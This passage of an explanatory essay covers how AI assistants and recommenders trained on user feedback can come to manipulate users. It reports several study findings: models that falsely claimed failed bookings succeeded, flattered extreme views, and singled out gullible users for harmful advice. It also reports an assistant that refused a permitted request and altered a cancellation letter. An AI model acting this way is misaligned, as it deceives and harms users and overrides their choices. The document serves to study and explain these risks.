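Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, tries to avoid this by adding a condition called procedural independence. A person has to identify with the influences that motivate her, and the process by which she comes to identify with them must also meet certain standards. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that some people meet both conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. If manipulation violates procedural independence, anyone applying Dworkin's test to Ruth must first decide whether the coach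 manipulated her, which was the original difficulty.

### The history of a desire

John Christman and Alfred Mele think that a person's autonomy depends on how she came to have her desires. Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), compares two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works very hard because, over many years, she has come to value hard work. Beth has other priorities until her dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now endorses her long hours as wholeheartedly as Ann does, so anyone who looks only at their present desires has to judge them equally autonomous. Mele holds that Beth isn't autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mental life and left her with values she cannot shed.

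Ruth falls somewhere between Ann and Beth. Nobody changed her overnight, and she could have thought about each message and disagreed with it. But training had selected the praise, the rest days and the streak because they brought people back, and she saw them only one at a time, so she never had a chance to think about the pattern. It is hard to say whether that counts as bypassing her reasoning. Mele's example was designed to be much clearer.

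Christman's original test, from 1991, gives a firmer answer. A desire is not autonomous if the person would have resisted its development had she paid attention to that process, with nothing interfering with her ability to reflect. Suppose that in the second month someone had shown Ruth a chart of the coach's messages, explained that they favoured solo training, and told her why. If she would have objected, her preference is not autonomous, however content she is now.

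Christman later changed the question to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. This change matters a lot when the influence is gradual. Ruth might have been furious about the chart in the second month but might shrug at it today, possibly because of her months with the coach.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups Christman and Mele with philosophers who stress the capacity to reason about one's own motives. On this view, someone whose education left her unable to question her attitudes would be governed by her "programmers". Ruth can still question her attitudes, since if a friend asked why she left the club, she could think it over and might change her mind. Gradual influence can leave a person able to reason about her motives while giving her few occasions to do so.

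Any test based on a preference's history also has to allow for upbringing, because parents give children habits and values long before the children can assess them. A condition strict enough to rule out Ruth's preference might also rule out most people's religion, manners and taste in food. This matters because adults who count as autonomous are also thought responsible for their actions and entitled to run their own lives. Critics have reason to be careful, since members of oppressed groups are among those deemed non-autonomous for failing to meet some theorist's criteria, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Telling Ruth that her happiness doesn't count would be insulting, and it would give others an excuse to decide for her.

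One can criticise the coach without saying this about Ruth. Christman's survey *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), following Thomas Hill, distinguishes autonomy as a psychological condition from autonomy as a right. The right protects people against interference with their ability to evaluate their own desires and choices, and a manipulator can violate it without destroying that ability. The coach's maker could therefore have wronged Ruth even if she is a competent adult whose present wishes everyone should respect.

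### Wants that shrink to fit the options

Contentment can also come from having nothing better available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it adjusts, through a process the person isn't aware of, to what she can get. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what is possible, and with learning, in which she tries the alternatives and discovers which she likes.

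This could easily have happened to Ruth. After she had missed enough Wednesdays, her friends stopped texting and the club gave her place to someone else. She could then only train alone, and she may have come to prefer it for that reason. The coach would have needed only to keep her away from the club until she could no longer go back, without having to persuade her that solo training was better.

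Elster also observes that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the lost options return, while preferences based on learning tend to last. The club could test Ruth's preference by inviting her back while the coach stayed silent for a month. If she rejoined and was soon as keen as ever, her contentment had probably been adaptive. If she went twice and remembered how much she disliked the small talk, her contentment was based on something she had learned about herself.

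Elster's idea doesn't cover every kind of gradual influence. A coach could change what Ruth enjoys while all her options stay open. Her preference would have adapted to the coach's messages, not to a lack of alternatives. Adaptation also isn't always bad. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adjusted to a real limit, and few people would want to talk her out of it.

### Friends, teachers and therapists

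Much of the case against the coach also applies to a good friend. Ruth may have joined the running club because somebody kept telling her how much fun it was. Teachers give pupils interests they never asked for, therapists help clients want different things, and people often thank them for it years later.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and argues that people form preferences by interacting with others and with their tools. It reviews research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, and favoured a medical treatment when its description mentioned survival instead of mortality, although the odds were the same. Even asking people what they want can change their answer. Many institutions also shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and health services try to make smokers want to stop. An assistant that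 talks to someone every day can't avoid having some effect on their preferences, so a rule against changing them would be impossible to follow.

Gratitude is some evidence that an influence was good, but members of cults are often grateful too. The purpose of the influence is more telling. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson describes how a psychoanalyst partly treats the patient as someone to be managed instead of responding to them as an equal. The analyst aims to make this unnecessary by helping the patient act from conscious purposes instead of unconscious ones. Parents are in a similar position with young children, whom they gradually come to treat as responsible people.

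Good therapists and parents therefore try to help the other person need them less. The coach's reward favors the opposite, because a user who no longer needs the app stops opening it. Some therapists do keep clients too long, and many apps teach people lasting skills. Still, this incentive is a reason to be suspicious of the coach even if Ruth doesn't complain.

### Which changes of value are legitimate?

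If some influence on people's values is unavoidable, the task is to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, warns that AI systems could change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes.

Nora Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it happened, not by the values that result. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and listens attentively for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches a stream of jazz videos that a recommender system happens to show, and becomes obsessed. Ammann considers how far each person directed the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By these criteria, Daniel's change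 is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's is unclear. Finley never set out to love jazz but could have stopped watching, though the platform may have weakened that ability.

Ruth is most like Finley. Being able to correct a change doesn't help people much if they haven't noticed it. Ruth was always free to delete the app, but she had no reason to, because she didn't know anything was pushing her away from the club.

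Ammann's standard also excludes some changes that people might welcome. Having a child may be wise even though a person can't stop halfway. Ammann accepts that the standard would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, but thinks that giving up the standard would risk something much worse.

Kanwal and Tran propose a longer list of requirements. They want a person's values to develop in a way that is coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on good information, protected from manipulation, and empowering when the future is uncertain. Ruth's new preference could easily meet the first two. The coach is open to criticism on the other three, though a regulator would still need to decide what counts as manipulation.

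An assistant can also do harm by treating its user as the person they used to be. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override a current instruction without the user's permission. In one public report, an assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, which it took as a sign of procrastination. Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people. In one condition, the assistant was supposed to write a cancellation letter but wrote one that only suspended the arrangement, and 75% of participants sent it. Some may have decided that suspension was a good idea, but 11 of those who sent it said their final intention was to cancel.

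Yang makes an exception when a user has asked the assistant to uphold a lasting rule. Alice, for example, told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, so it could enforce that rule without overriding her. The exception doesn't apply to Ruth's coach, because she never asked it to keep her away from her friends.

### Situational disempowerment

Researchers who want to measure harm to autonomy need a definition they can apply without knowing someone's whole life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, devised one for a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

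- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are inauthentic, meaning out of keeping with their own values;
- their actions are misaligned with their values.

An interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it moves them in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest, which is home to endangered species, is degraded scrubland. She might instead know the facts but give in to pressure she doesn't notice to put economic needs ahead of the environment. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and let the assistant draft a public comment that doesn't express her view.

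The definition is about outcomes, so nobody has to prove that the assistant intended anything or that the person has lost an ability. The woman with the misleading public comment, for example, is still able to write a better one. The definition also covers honest mistakes, which makes it broader than manipulation.

Sharma and colleagues don't treat behaviour change, deference or loss of skill as disempowering on their own, though critics of technology often worry about all three. Most technology is meant to change behaviour, and a new habit may suit someone's values better than the old one. Children rightly defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to let another person take charge. Someone who follows advice may still see the world accurately and act on what matters to them. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars without losing any power to live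 as she wants. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to perceive the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act accordingly.

Under this definition, the fact that Ruth trains alone does not show that her autonomy has been harmed. It would matter if she had come to believe, wrongly, that club runs were injuring her, or if she still cared deeply about friendship but had arranged her week so that she saw nobody. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. This distinction helps in judging gradual influence, because a person's taste for solo workouts can change within months while the value she places on friendship stays the same and can be compared with how she now lives.

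Comparing a person's actions with their values won't reveal the harm if the influence also changes their deeper values. If Ruth stopped caring about friendship altogether, her actions would match her values again, and only the history of the change could show that something had gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues could rarely see that history because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. They found some users who sent messages the assistant had drafted and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Such regret is good evidence of a mismatch between actions and values, but people like Ruth don't express it.

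Small distortions can also build on one another. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who acts on inauthentic values may end up in circumstances that reflect those values instead of her own, much as people can "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades. Each Wednesday that Ruth stays home makes staying home the next week feel slightly more natural, and leaves her with fewer friends who might ask what happened.

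### Manipulation, dependence and delegation

Manipulation, dependence and delegation can harm autonomy in different ways, or not at all, but critics of AI companions and coaches often confuse them. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it affects someone's reasoning. A person is dependent on an agent to the extent that they would manage badly without it. They delegate when they decide to let the agent handle something.

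Manipulation, dependence and delegation can occur separately. A guilt trip that persuades someone to keep a subscription for one more month is manipulation, but it creates no lasting dependence. Someone who can no longer find the way across town without a phone is dependent on it, though nobody has manipulated them. A busy parent who lets an agent choose the week's groceries has delegated a chore and could take it back the following week.

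According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether people who freely choose to live under someone else's command are autonomous. Some deny that they are, however free the original choice was. Others object that this view reserves autonomy for ways of life the philosopher approves of. Sharma and colleagues warn that such arrangements could be harmful, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards, but don't treat them as harmful in themselves.

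Delegation to an AI agent is voluntary if the user chose it, understands roughly what she has handed over, and can still take it back. She can lose the ability to take it back without anyone deciding that she should. Suppose Ruth let the coach choose her rest days because she was busy. After ten months, she may no longer be able to tell from her own body when she needs rest. Unlike the sailor's star-reading, that is a skill she needs to see her own situation accurately. Losing it would also make her easier to manipulate, because she could no longer tell whether "rest on Wednesday" was good advice.

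The coach could prevent this by occasionally asking her to plan a week herself. Training on return visits would reinforce such requests only if they brought her back to the app.

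## Why would an agent rewarded by its users learn to change them?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward, whether by serving the user or by changing them. It therefore favours changing the user whenever the extra reward from a changed user, over the period that the training counts, exceeds the reward lost in changing them.

Carroll and colleagues showed this mathematically in 2024, in the paper that introduced Alice and Bob. Their argument is about the best possible policy for a given reward. Real training may never find that policy, so the argument shows the direction in which training pushes an agent, but not how far the agent will move in that direction.

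### A model in which the user can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability that an action in one situation leads to another situation, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, H. The reward function stays the same, which suits a video game where a pellet is always worth the same number of points, but a person may score the same message differently in October than in March.

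Carroll and colleagues therefore define a dynamic-reward MDP, which has five parts:

- S, the set of situations s, such as the day of the week and what is in the user's calendar;
- Θ, the set of cognitive states θ that the user could be in;
- A, the set of actions a open to the agent, such as the messages it could send;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a user in state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′;
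- R(s, a, s′; θ), the score that a user in state θ would give to that step.

The user's cognitive state, θ, appears in both the last two parts. The agent's actions can change θ, and θ determines how the user scores the agent's actions.

A cognitive state includes anything about a person that affects the scores they give, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods of learning rewards from people can't distinguish a settled preference from a passing mood or a false belief. If a user starts to feel guilty about quitting, or stops caring about her friends, her cognitive state, θ, has changed, even though the guilt may be gone by morning.

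A designer could treat the user's mind as one more fact about the situation and keep a single reward function, but would still have to decide which version of the user's preferences that function should use. The most obvious choice is to score each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment, and this causes much of the trouble described below.

### Influence compared with a no-AI baseline

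Ruth might have left her running club even without the coach, perhaps because she started a new job. To separate an agent's effects from changes like this, Carroll and colleagues imagine an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. Under this policy, the user would still pass through some sequence of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The probabilities of the possible sequences form the no-AI baseline, and a policy influences the user if it changes those probabilities.

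An agent has an influence incentive when every policy that is optimal for the chosen objective influences the user. The definition includes influence that is a side effect, so an agent can have one without representing the user's mind. It also includes good influence, such as a maths tutor's.

It is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. For the coach, it could mean sending no messages, sending everyone the same reminder, or never having been installed. Carroll and colleagues admit that the choice can be somewhat arbitrary. In one of their examples, they count showing ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on users' upvotes would probably do that by default. Kanwal and Tran add that the right baseline can depend on a person's culture and stage of development.

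### Bob and the conspiracy content, in numbers

An AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, it either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. If it shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he stays or becomes his ordinary self again.

Ordinary Bob gives the system +10 for doing nothing and −100 for conspiracy content. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives it −100 for doing nothing and +100 for conspiracy content.

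Suppose Bob scores each step as it happens. He gives the first piece of conspiracy content −100 points, because he is still his ordinary self when he sees it, and gives each later piece 100. Over H steps, showing him the content every time earns the system −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200 points, while doing nothing earns 10H. Influencing him earns more when 90H > 200, which means three or more steps.

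The table gives the totals for horizons of one to four steps. Its last two columns show what the agent would earn from the same influence if every step were scored by Bob's initial preferences or by his final ones. If the agent does nothing, Bob's preferences don't change, so the total is the same under all three scoring methods.

| Steps counted | Do nothing | Influence, current preferences | Influence, initial preferences | Influence, final preferences |
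|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | −400 | 400 |

With current preferences, the best policy leaves Bob alone when training counts one or two steps, but turns him into a conspiracy theorist when it counts three. Bob's preferences and the system's abilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the number of steps.

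Making Bob hate conspiracy content more doesn't solve the problem. If ordinary Bob scored it at −1,000, influencing him would still earn the agent more total reward from the thirteenth step, which is less than two weeks for an app he opens every day. He could block the influence only by lowering his score further as the horizon grew. Carroll and colleagues point out that the other Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

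A more basic objection is that the sum makes no sense. It treats 100 points from one Bob as cancelling 100 points from the other, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare the satisfaction of a person's earlier and later selves like this. But a company that adds up clicks is making this comparison, even if nobody there realizes it.

The same numbers fit an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and doesn't want the trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she is energised, she wants it to nudge her, including when she gets tired. An agent trained on her current preferences would start nudging her at the same three-step horizon, and many people would welcome this.

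### Scoring by current, initial or final preferences

Most commercial feedback records current preferences. A user taps a heart or comes back the next day because of how they feel then, and a recommender trained by reinforcement learning adds up these signals over time. Some measures of personalisation also rely on current preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with users over long histories, scores each reply by how well it fits the user's present state. This is sensible because life events in the simulated users' histories change their preferences, and an assistant gains nothing by changing them itself. The risk arises when an agent is scored by current preferences and can also affect them.

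Such an agent may even act against preferences that the user holds the whole time. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person in an ordinary state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the same person in an influenced state scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states. Over three steps, though, the agent earns 15 points by leaving them alone and 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 by influencing them twice and then stopping. Influence earns more because it leads the person to give higher scores to both actions. A chatbot could similarly earn higher ratings by putting its users in a good mood, without giving better answers.

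A developer could reward the agent according to the user's initial preferences and ignore any later change. This works for ordinary Bob, as the table shows. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracy content forever, and to draw him back in if he somehow loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept him in the same state, he will probably give the same answers.

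An agent that maximises only a user's initial preferences, ignoring all later ones, can also have an incentive to change the user, if what the user first wanted would change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to start, which his initial preferences strongly favour. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it. An assistant that maximised his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him, however miserable he became.

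One reason to score an agent by its user's final preferences is that people often understand an experience only when they look back on it. But this method gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate. In Bob's case, even a system that plans only one step ahead scores higher by influencing him, because only his changed preferences count. It gets 100 points for influencing him and 10 for doing nothing.

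Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this. People compare replies after reading them, so a reply can influence their judgment by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out something inconvenient. The resemblance is loose, because the people rating replies are often paid annotators, not the users the model will later talk to. Ruth's case fits better, because if the coach's maker asked her after ten months whether she was happy with her training, she would judge it by preferences the coach had helped to shape.

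Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including some designed to prevent influence, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

### What the planning horizon changes

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons were safer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by showing that the horizon affects influence in three separate ways.

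One effect of lengthening the horizon is to add to the kinds of influence an agent could discover in training, without removing any. Some influence, such as teaching a difficult idea or wearing down a friendship, takes many steps. If it takes at least 50, an agent trained on 10 steps at a time can't carry it out during training.

A longer horizon also gives the agent more time to make up for any reward it loses while influencing the user, as it did with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in their Theorem 1. It assumes that there are finitely many situations, that nothing happens by chance, and that the user has only two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. Suppose that, in the long run, some policy earns more per step from the changed user than any policy can earn from the unchanged one. Then, if the user's current preferences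 determine the score and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the user.

The proof works because the loss from changing someone is fixed, while the benefit keeps growing. Suppose steering Ruth away from her club annoys her enough that the coach loses 20 visits, but afterwards brings one extra visit a week. The coach recovers its loss after 20 weeks, so training would discourage the change with a horizon of a month but encourage it with a horizon of a year. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who goes back to normal whenever the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is much the same.

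A short horizon can also encourage manipulation, because the agent ignores the later losses its influence causes. Clickbait is the standard example. A misleading headline gets a click now, but the disappointed reader then trusts the site less and enjoys its later recommendations less. In Carroll and colleagues' model, an agent that counts only the next click shows clickbait to a trusting reader, while one that looks two or more steps ahead chooses real news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough to reward the agent for getting users addicted.

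Sycophancy can also take just one step, because a language model can pick up a user's opinions from their message and flatter the user in its next reply. So the one-step horizon that Nie and colleagues used for Meta's AI characters doesn't rule out sycophancy.

No general rule gives a safe horizon length. Carroll and colleagues construct one case in which influencing the user is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, because the user slowly tires of what they have been led to want. In another case, which is deliberately contrived, influence is optimal exactly when the number of steps is odd.

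An agent's horizon can also be hard to identify. Suppose the coach sends whichever message each morning has the highest predicted chance of keeping the user subscribed for 90 days. It plans no further than that one message, so its designers might call it short-sighted. Every month, they retrain the predictor on what happened to users who received the coach's messages. In the first month, the predictor learns which messages work well when followed by the old coach's behaviour, then in the second month which work well when followed by the improved coach's, and so on. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would find. The effective horizon is then as long as the longest period in the metric, here 90 days.

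### Simulated recommender systems

Before chatbots were common, researchers studied the problem in recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos that a person sees. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a system that its owner judges by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can improve its accuracy by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, whether or not the change is harmful.

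They first tested whether an agent trained to maximise only its immediate reward would ignore later rewards. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point and increased its reward at the next step by a full point, so an agent that ignored later rewards would always defect. With the simplest learning method, the agent nearly always defected.

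They then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many copies of the agent learned in parallel, and at intervals the loop replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, making small random changes to their settings. Each agent still trained only on its immediate reward. But agents that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their earlier cooperation when scores were compared, so the outer loop copied them. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Q-learning, another common method, sometimes failed without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

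Companies also run outer loops. Nie and colleagues used week-long comparisons to choose between versions of Meta's chat model, and these could favour a version whose influence took several days to bring a benefit. The selection is far weaker than in the simulation because there are only a handful of versions to choose from, but it acts on the same kind of delayed benefit.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where a small neural network learned to predict which articles users would click. Seeing a topic at the top of the page made a user more interested in it, and types of user who liked what they saw visited more often. Over 20 trials, adding population-based training made the network accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up the whole audience.

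The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so it can't show that real news sites change their readers in this way. It does show that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the measure of success stays the same. The extra shift appeared only in networks that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

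Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked for a strategy that appears more deliberate. They call user tampering learnable if a system could increase its reward by affecting users' later preferences. They say a system exploits it only if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

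Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earned one point per click. Users came in five types, from strong left to strong right. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Showing partisan users an article from the other side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a 75% chance. They based this effect, in greatly simplified form, on research in which seeing opposing views on social media increased people's polarisation.

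The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. By then they were more likely to click on left-wing articles, which it showed them for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose preferences it couldn't shift, mostly got what they already liked. The strategy reappeared whenever the researchers retrained the system, and it carried over to types of user that weren't included in its training.

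This is the clearest early demonstration of an agent giving up immediate reward to change people in ways that bring it more reward later. Yet a much simpler policy, which recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had received the most clicks, did about as well. A developer could have had nearly as many clicks without a policy built around polarising people, but training kept producing that policy.

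### Could real training find such strategies?

Critics can accept all this and still doubt that it matters in practice. The theorem describes optimal policies, and the simulations have only a few types of user and effects that the researchers built in. A real coach would have to discover that a message in February makes someone more likely to open the app in November, despite the thousands of other things that happen to them in between. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive exists, whether a training method can respond to it, and whether an agent acts on it, and a weak learner may never act on an incentive that exists in theory.

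Some of the evidence supports the critics. In the news simulation, less accurate networks showed no extra shift. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy, because the deep-learning version used in industry might have settled on a good, safe policy and missed the tampering one. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built on their work by rewarding simulated recommenders for manipulating users, but didn't claim that such manipulation was happening or even possible with the systems of the time. Carroll and colleagues concede that their retraining argument assumes accurate long-term predictions, which are hard to get when users keep changing. They also concede that real recommenders filter and reorder what they show.

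This is a good reason to doubt that a product would learn an elaborate plan like the polarising recommender's, which requires losing clicks for a while to gain more later. But if users are protected by the weakness of current learning methods, that protection will shrink as the methods improve, and a developer who upgrades the training to get a better product may not notice the loss.

The objection also does little to rule out influence that is rewarded quickly, such as a guilt trip that brings a user back the next day. A language model can imitate the guilt trips in human writing, so training doesn't have to produce them from scratch.

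Gradual influence may not need a long horizon either. Suppose that praising Ruth's solo sessions makes her slightly more likely to open the app the next morning. Training that rewards only next-morning use will favour the praise every day, and ten months of it could change what she wants. She could leave the club without any part of the system having planned it, and a developer who checked the training would find a horizon of one day.

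## What happened when language models were trained on simulated users' approval?

Some ways of influencing a user earn reward immediately, so an agent could learn them without planning far ahead. In a paper published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Williams and Carroll tested whether ordinary training on user feedback would teach language models to influence users in these ways. They trained small models on the approval of simulated users. In all four settings, the models learned to earn approval in ways that harmed or deceived the user. In one setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful replies, and the model learned to give harmful replies to those users while still treating the others well.

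In this early demonstration, the main model had eight billion weights and no real people took part. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment with different models and training methods, with more mixed results.

### The training loop

Williams and Carroll started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through safety training. In most runs, each round of further training had five steps:

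1. For each environment, the model held one conversation from each of 160 different openings.
2. A second model, standing in for the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The ten conversations with the highest ratings counted as a thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as a thumbs-down. The researchers discarded the rest.
4. An algorithm adjusted the first model's weights to make replies like those in the top ten more likely, and replies like those in the bottom ten less likely.
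5. The adjusted model began the next round.

The fourth step uses an algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad for each reply, so it suits the thumbs-up data that companies already have. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message, which users seldom do. The whole loop imitates how a company releases a chatbot, collects reactions and retrains it.

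The rating model assigned each rating k a probability p(k), and the reward was the weighted average, the sum of k × p(k). If it assigned 70% to an 8 and 30% to a 6, the reward was 7.4. Williams and Carroll derived the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from these scores because language models were very bad at imitating people who only occasionally press a button.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 openings on 28 topics. No run used the same opening twice, so the model being trained couldn't succeed by memorising replies. Williams and Carroll trained until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably release that one.

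### What the model learned in each setting

In the therapy setting, simulated users told a chatbot about a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft. Williams and Carroll first made every user gameable, meaning that the user could be led to give positive feedback to a harmful reply. For example, the rating model's instructions described an overspender who wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to spend. The trained model learned to encourage whatever the user was tempted to do. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more. The model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

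In the booking setting, users asked an agent to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always returned an error that only the agent could see. Users tended to give low ratings when the agent admitted the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details without mentioning the error, or to suggest that the user might not want to go after all.

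In the action-advice setting, simulated users were undecided about doing something risky for the first time. The model gave its advice, the user either went ahead or didn't, and the conversation continued. Users who went ahead always enjoyed it, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers. It told a transplant patient who was tired of side effects that missing one dose of medication probably wouldn't matter, then congratulated the patient for skipping it. Of the four settings, this one is closest to the influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' mathematics, because the model got more reward by changing what the user did next.

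In the political setting, users asked for the model's opinion in words that hinted at their own. The model was already fairly sycophantic before this training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views. When one user asked whether violence is sometimes necessary in politics, the model praised Stalin's results.

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This surprised Williams and Carroll, because their method samples replies at random and reinforces the best-rated ones, without searching for new strategies, and the best-rated replies often went against the model's earlier safety training. Small differences between acceptable replies seem to have been enough to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. This weakens the case for doubting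 that real training would find harmful strategies that earn approval within a reply or two.

### Singling out the users who reward harm

Few people seeking help with an addiction would approve of a chatbot encouraging it, so Williams and Carroll divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Gameable users still rewarded replies that validated the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded replies that discouraged it. The opening of each conversation included notes about the user, like those in a chatbot's memory. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

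Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the other 98% suitable advice. The researchers gave one trained model identical messages from an independent and a gullible version of Mateo, a chef who had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. The model praised the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak, and that his wife should be more submissive.

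A model that can identify the users who want harmful encouragement gains by treating them differently, however few they are. Suppose users give an 8 to a reply they want and a 3 to one they don't, and 2% want harmful encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.9, and encouraging everyone earns only 3.1. Encouraging the 2% and advising the rest earns 8, the highest possible average. That is only 0.1 more than good advice for everyone, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice the change.

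Harm to gameable users was about the same whatever their share of the population. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a shorter post about the experiment, suggests that the number of examples matters more than the share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If this is right, a popular product would be at greater risk than a small one, because 2% of 100 million users is two million people.

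Williams and Carroll ran further tests in which half the users were gameable but the clues were different. In one, the notes gave only a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes, which suggests that labelling people as gullible had not made the task too easy. The word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first, so it produced fewer harmful replies for the training to reinforce.

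In another test, the model had no psychological notes, and gameable users' messages differed only subtly from other users' messages. The model struggled to tell the two groups apart from one message but could do so after a second exchange. When even the opening messages were identical, it could rely only on how people responded, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Keeping psychological notes out of an agent's memory would therefore be a weak protection, and might shift some of the harm to people who never rewarded harmful behavior.

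### Two attempted fixes

Williams and Carroll first tried to keep the model safe by mixing examples of good behaviour into every round of training. The examples came from two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, one from Anthropic and one called PKU SafeRLHF. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, and only in some settings, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

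They then tried removing the bad examples. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations that were about to enter training and vetoed any it considered harmful. The researchers tested four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful replies;
- a long list of ethical principles to check replies against;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2;
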